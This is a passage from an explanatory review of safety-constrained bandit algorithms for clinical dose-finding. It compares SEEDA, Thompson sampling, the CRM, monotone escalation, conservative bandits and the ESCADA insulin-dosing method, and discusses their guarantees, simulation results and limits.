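| Thompson sampling, separate priors | 46% | 32% | 56% |
| CRM | 63% | 36% | 60% |

SEEDA-Plateau is a version of SEEDA that assumes benefit levels off as the dose rises. With SEEDA, about 109 fewer of the 900 patients would have a toxicity than with Thompson sampling, but about 38 fewer would benefit. That seems a good trade if the toxicities are serious. The CRM did worst on safety, probably because it is designed to find the dose whose risk is closest to 35%, which favors a dose with a 45% risk over one with a 20% risk.

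The table also shows that a limit on average risk is a weak safeguard. Thompson sampling gave nearly half of its patients a dose above the limit, yet its average risk of 32% was below 35% because other patients received very safe doses.

Shen and colleagues also prove that the expected number of patients given an unsafe dose stays below a fixed limit, however large the trial. For two unsafe doses, one term in this limit is 1/ε², where ε is a small constant from the proof. If ε is 0.1, this term alone is 100 patients. The TGN1412 trial planned to enrol 32 people, so neither the proof nor a simulation with 900 patients gives much information about a trial of that size.

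Two further tests took the benefit of each dose from real trial data, but the researchers made up the toxicity rates because the data included none. In one test, the two highest doses caused toxicity in 60% and 80% of patients. SEEDA gave each of these doses to only one of the 300 groups, because it must try every dose once. On average, about four of those six patients would have toxicity. Thompson sampling with separate priors gave the two doses to 88% of patients. The comparison with the 3+3 rule is unusable because the percentages reported for that rule are the same in all three tests, although the doses and risks differ.

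### The cost of only moving up

Dose escalation replaces the compulsory first try with a gradual increase. Chen (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Requiring Monotone Arm Sequences*, studies the strictest version, in which each patient's dose must be at least as high as the one before:

d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_T

This constraint is guaranteed to hold for every patient, but it restricts the order of the doses, not their toxicity. It slows learning because the algorithm can't return to a dose it has passed, so each step up requires data from enough patients to establish with fair confidence that the current dose isn't the best one.

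Chen proves that when doses can only increase, the best achievable regret over T patients grows as T^(3/4), compared with T^(2/3) when the algorithm can choose doses in any order. Ignoring constants, that is 178 instead of 100 for 1,000 patients. Halving the regret per patient takes 16 times as many patients with the restriction and 8 times as many without it. These rates assume that reward rises to a single peak and then falls. Otherwise, regret can grow in proportion to the number of patients, since the algorithm may pass the best dose while checking whether a higher one is better.

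In *Adaptive Seamless Dose-Finding Trials*, Chen and Khademi (2024) find the same two rates for trials that measure both benefit and toxicity. Their method is nonparametric, so it doesn't need a formula like the CRM's. As Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri explain, it assumes only that toxicity rises with dose and that benefit has a single peak. One version escalates the dose, then stops and keeps to the dose it has chosen. The other finds the safe range by bisection, repeatedly testing a middle dose and discarding the half of the doses that the result rules out, and then runs a UCB algorithm within that range.

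Five halvings narrow the dose range to a thirty-second of its original width, whereas escalation in equally small steps could take 32 steps. But the first person in a bisection search gets a dose from the middle of the range. For TGN1412, that would have been about 2.5 mg per kilogram, 25 times the dose that caused the harm. Chen and Khademi recommend the escalating version when little is known about toxicity and the faster one when more is known. In a first-in-human trial, the escalating version is worth the slower learning.

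In simulations with synthetic and real data, both versions matched or clearly beat three standard methods.

### Staying close to standard care

When patients already have a treatment that works reasonably well, designers can set a limit relative to it. The algorithm in *Conservative Bandits* (2016) must satisfy

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total reward if everyone had received standard care

after every patient, not just at the end. The difference between the two sides works as a budget. Suppose standard care succeeds in 70% of patients and α is 0.1. In expectation, each patient on standard care adds 0.07 to the budget. A patient on a new drug could cost as much as 0.63, if the drug never works. The algorithm therefore gives standard care to the first nine patients and can give the new drug to the tenth. If α is 0.01, it has to wait for the hundredth.

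This moves the risk away from the first patients. But the limit applies to the total outcome across patients, so the tenth patient may still get a useless drug because the first nine did well. The limit also slows learning, because while the algorithm must allow for the possibility that the drug never works, it can give the drug to only one patient in ten. The first ten results therefore take 100 patients.

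*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the same kind of limit to a bandit that uses patient features. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) points out that earlier methods satisfied such limits only for expected rewards, and only with high probability. Its own limit applies to the rewards actually received, and it suggests health care as a use. However, it assumes that the standard option always gives the same known reward. In medicine, the first patient on standard care may not recover, which would put the total reward below the limit before the algorithm had tried anything new.

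Recent work sets a stricter limit for each decision. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), every choice must satisfy

expected reward of the choice ≥ (1 − α) × expected reward of standard care

In the example, no patient could receive a treatment with an expected success rate below 63%. One patient's good result therefore can't justify giving another patient a treatment below that limit. The limit could also permanently exclude a completely new drug, because showing that the drug meets it requires giving the drug to someone. The limit is more practical for doses. If similar doses have similar effects, the algorithm can move away from the standard dose in small steps and learn from each one.

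In the multi-agent version, the limit applies to the average over all participants in a network. If these were hospitals, a treatment could meet the limit even if it did badly at one of them. Both papers assume that the reward of standard care is known, for example from historical data, which brings back the problem of confounded records.

None of these limits suits a trial in healthy volunteers, because the volunteers would stay well without the drug and no dose can improve their health.

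### Insulin: starting from a known safe dose

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood glucose too high, and too much can lower it to a life-threatening level. Insulin is an old drug, so the cold start here concerns a new patient, for whom a doctor can usually suggest a reasonable first dose. Demirel, Celik and Tekin (2021), in *ESCADA*, designed a bandit that starts from such doses and expands outwards. Its constraint is

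70 ≤ expected glucose after the meal ≤ 180 mg/dl, at every decision

All doses are guaranteed to meet this limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee covers the expected glucose level, so a single reading can still fall outside the range. It also requires at least one safe starting dose for every kind of meal.

The algorithm expands the safe range by assuming a maximum effect of changing the dose. Suppose the data show that 4 units of insulin lead to a glucose level between 130 and 150, and the algorithm assumes that one unit more or less changes the level by at most 20. The level could fall by 60 before reaching the lower limit of 70, which allows a change of 3 units. It could rise by only 30 before reaching the upper limit of 180, which allows 1.5. The algorithm uses the smaller change in both directions and accepts doses from 2.5 to 5.5 units. Among the safe doses that might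 reach the target of 112.5, it picks the one with the closest predicted level. If there are none, it picks the safe dose whose effect is most uncertain.

This rule is more cautious than necessary because it doesn't account for the direction of insulin's effect. Extra insulin lowers glucose, so the upper limit is no reason to forbid an increase. An algorithm that used this fact could go up to 7 units in the example.

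Demirel and colleagues tested ESCADA on 30 virtual patients in an FDA-approved diabetes simulator. Each patient received 15 doses for each of 30 different meals. The starting doses came from a standard dose calculator.

| Method | Low glucose, per 1,000 doses | High glucose, per 1,000 doses |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator alone | 61 | 143 |
| ESCADA without its safety limits | 18 | 49 |
| ESCADA | 3 | 15 |
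| ESCADA, starting from a tuned calculator | 0.7 | 2 |

The calculator's doses were not always safe, so the guarantee did not apply to the third row. ESCADA still moved towards better doses and caused far fewer errors than the calculator. The last row shows the value of starting with safe doses, but the researchers obtained those doses by adjusting the calculator to each virtual patient, which a clinic couldn't do for someone it had never treated. The safety of a new patient's first dose therefore depends on the calculator or doctor that supplied it.

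When the algorithm could apply what it learned from one meal to the others, the limits left average glucose only slightly further from the target, at 117 compared with 114 without them. They also halved the rate of low readings, which were already rare, from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 doses.

### When a limit hides the best dose

ESCADA is guaranteed to reach the best dose only if every dose between a safe starting dose and the best one is also safe, a condition Demirel and colleagues call a safe path. Insulin should meet this condition, because glucose falls steadily as the dose rises. A drug whose side effects were worst at medium doses would not meet it, and an algorithm starting below those doses would never find a better dose above them.

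The largest allowed step also depends on the assumed maximum effect of a change in dose. If the designers set it at 100 instead of 20 in the insulin example, the largest step falls from 1.5 units to 0.3. If they set it too low, the steps are larger but the guarantee no longer holds.

Bad luck can also cause a good drug to be rejected under a toxicity limit. Suppose the guesses in the CRM example are right, so that dose 3 harms 12% of patients. There is a 4% chance that at least two of the first three patients have a toxicity. After two toxicities, the estimated risk at even the lowest dose rises from 2% to 28%. With a strict limit of 25%, no dose would remain and the trial would end, although doses 1 to 4 were all acceptable. As with therapy B in the first section, no more outcomes would then be collected that could correct the error.

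That risk of losing a useful treatment is easy to accept for a drug like TGN1412, but harder when patients have advanced cancer and have run out of other options. Shen and colleagues note that such patients usually join early trials hoping to benefit.

### Use in real trials

According to Shen and colleagues, the 3+3 rule, the CRM and their variants were still the standard adaptive designs for dose-finding in 2020. The published tests of SEEDA and ESCADA are simulations. Demirel and colleagues say one reason is the danger of experimenting on patients.

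The aims of cancer trials have since moved closer to those of a bandit algorithm. The FDA's Project Optimus encourages companies to choose doses by weighing benefit against risk instead of seeking the highest tolerable dose. SEEDA already accounts for both benefit and risk, but it requires every dose to be tried and allows any dose not yet shown to be dangerous. Before using it in a first-in-human trial, a team would have to change it to increase doses gradually and allow only those that are probably safe.
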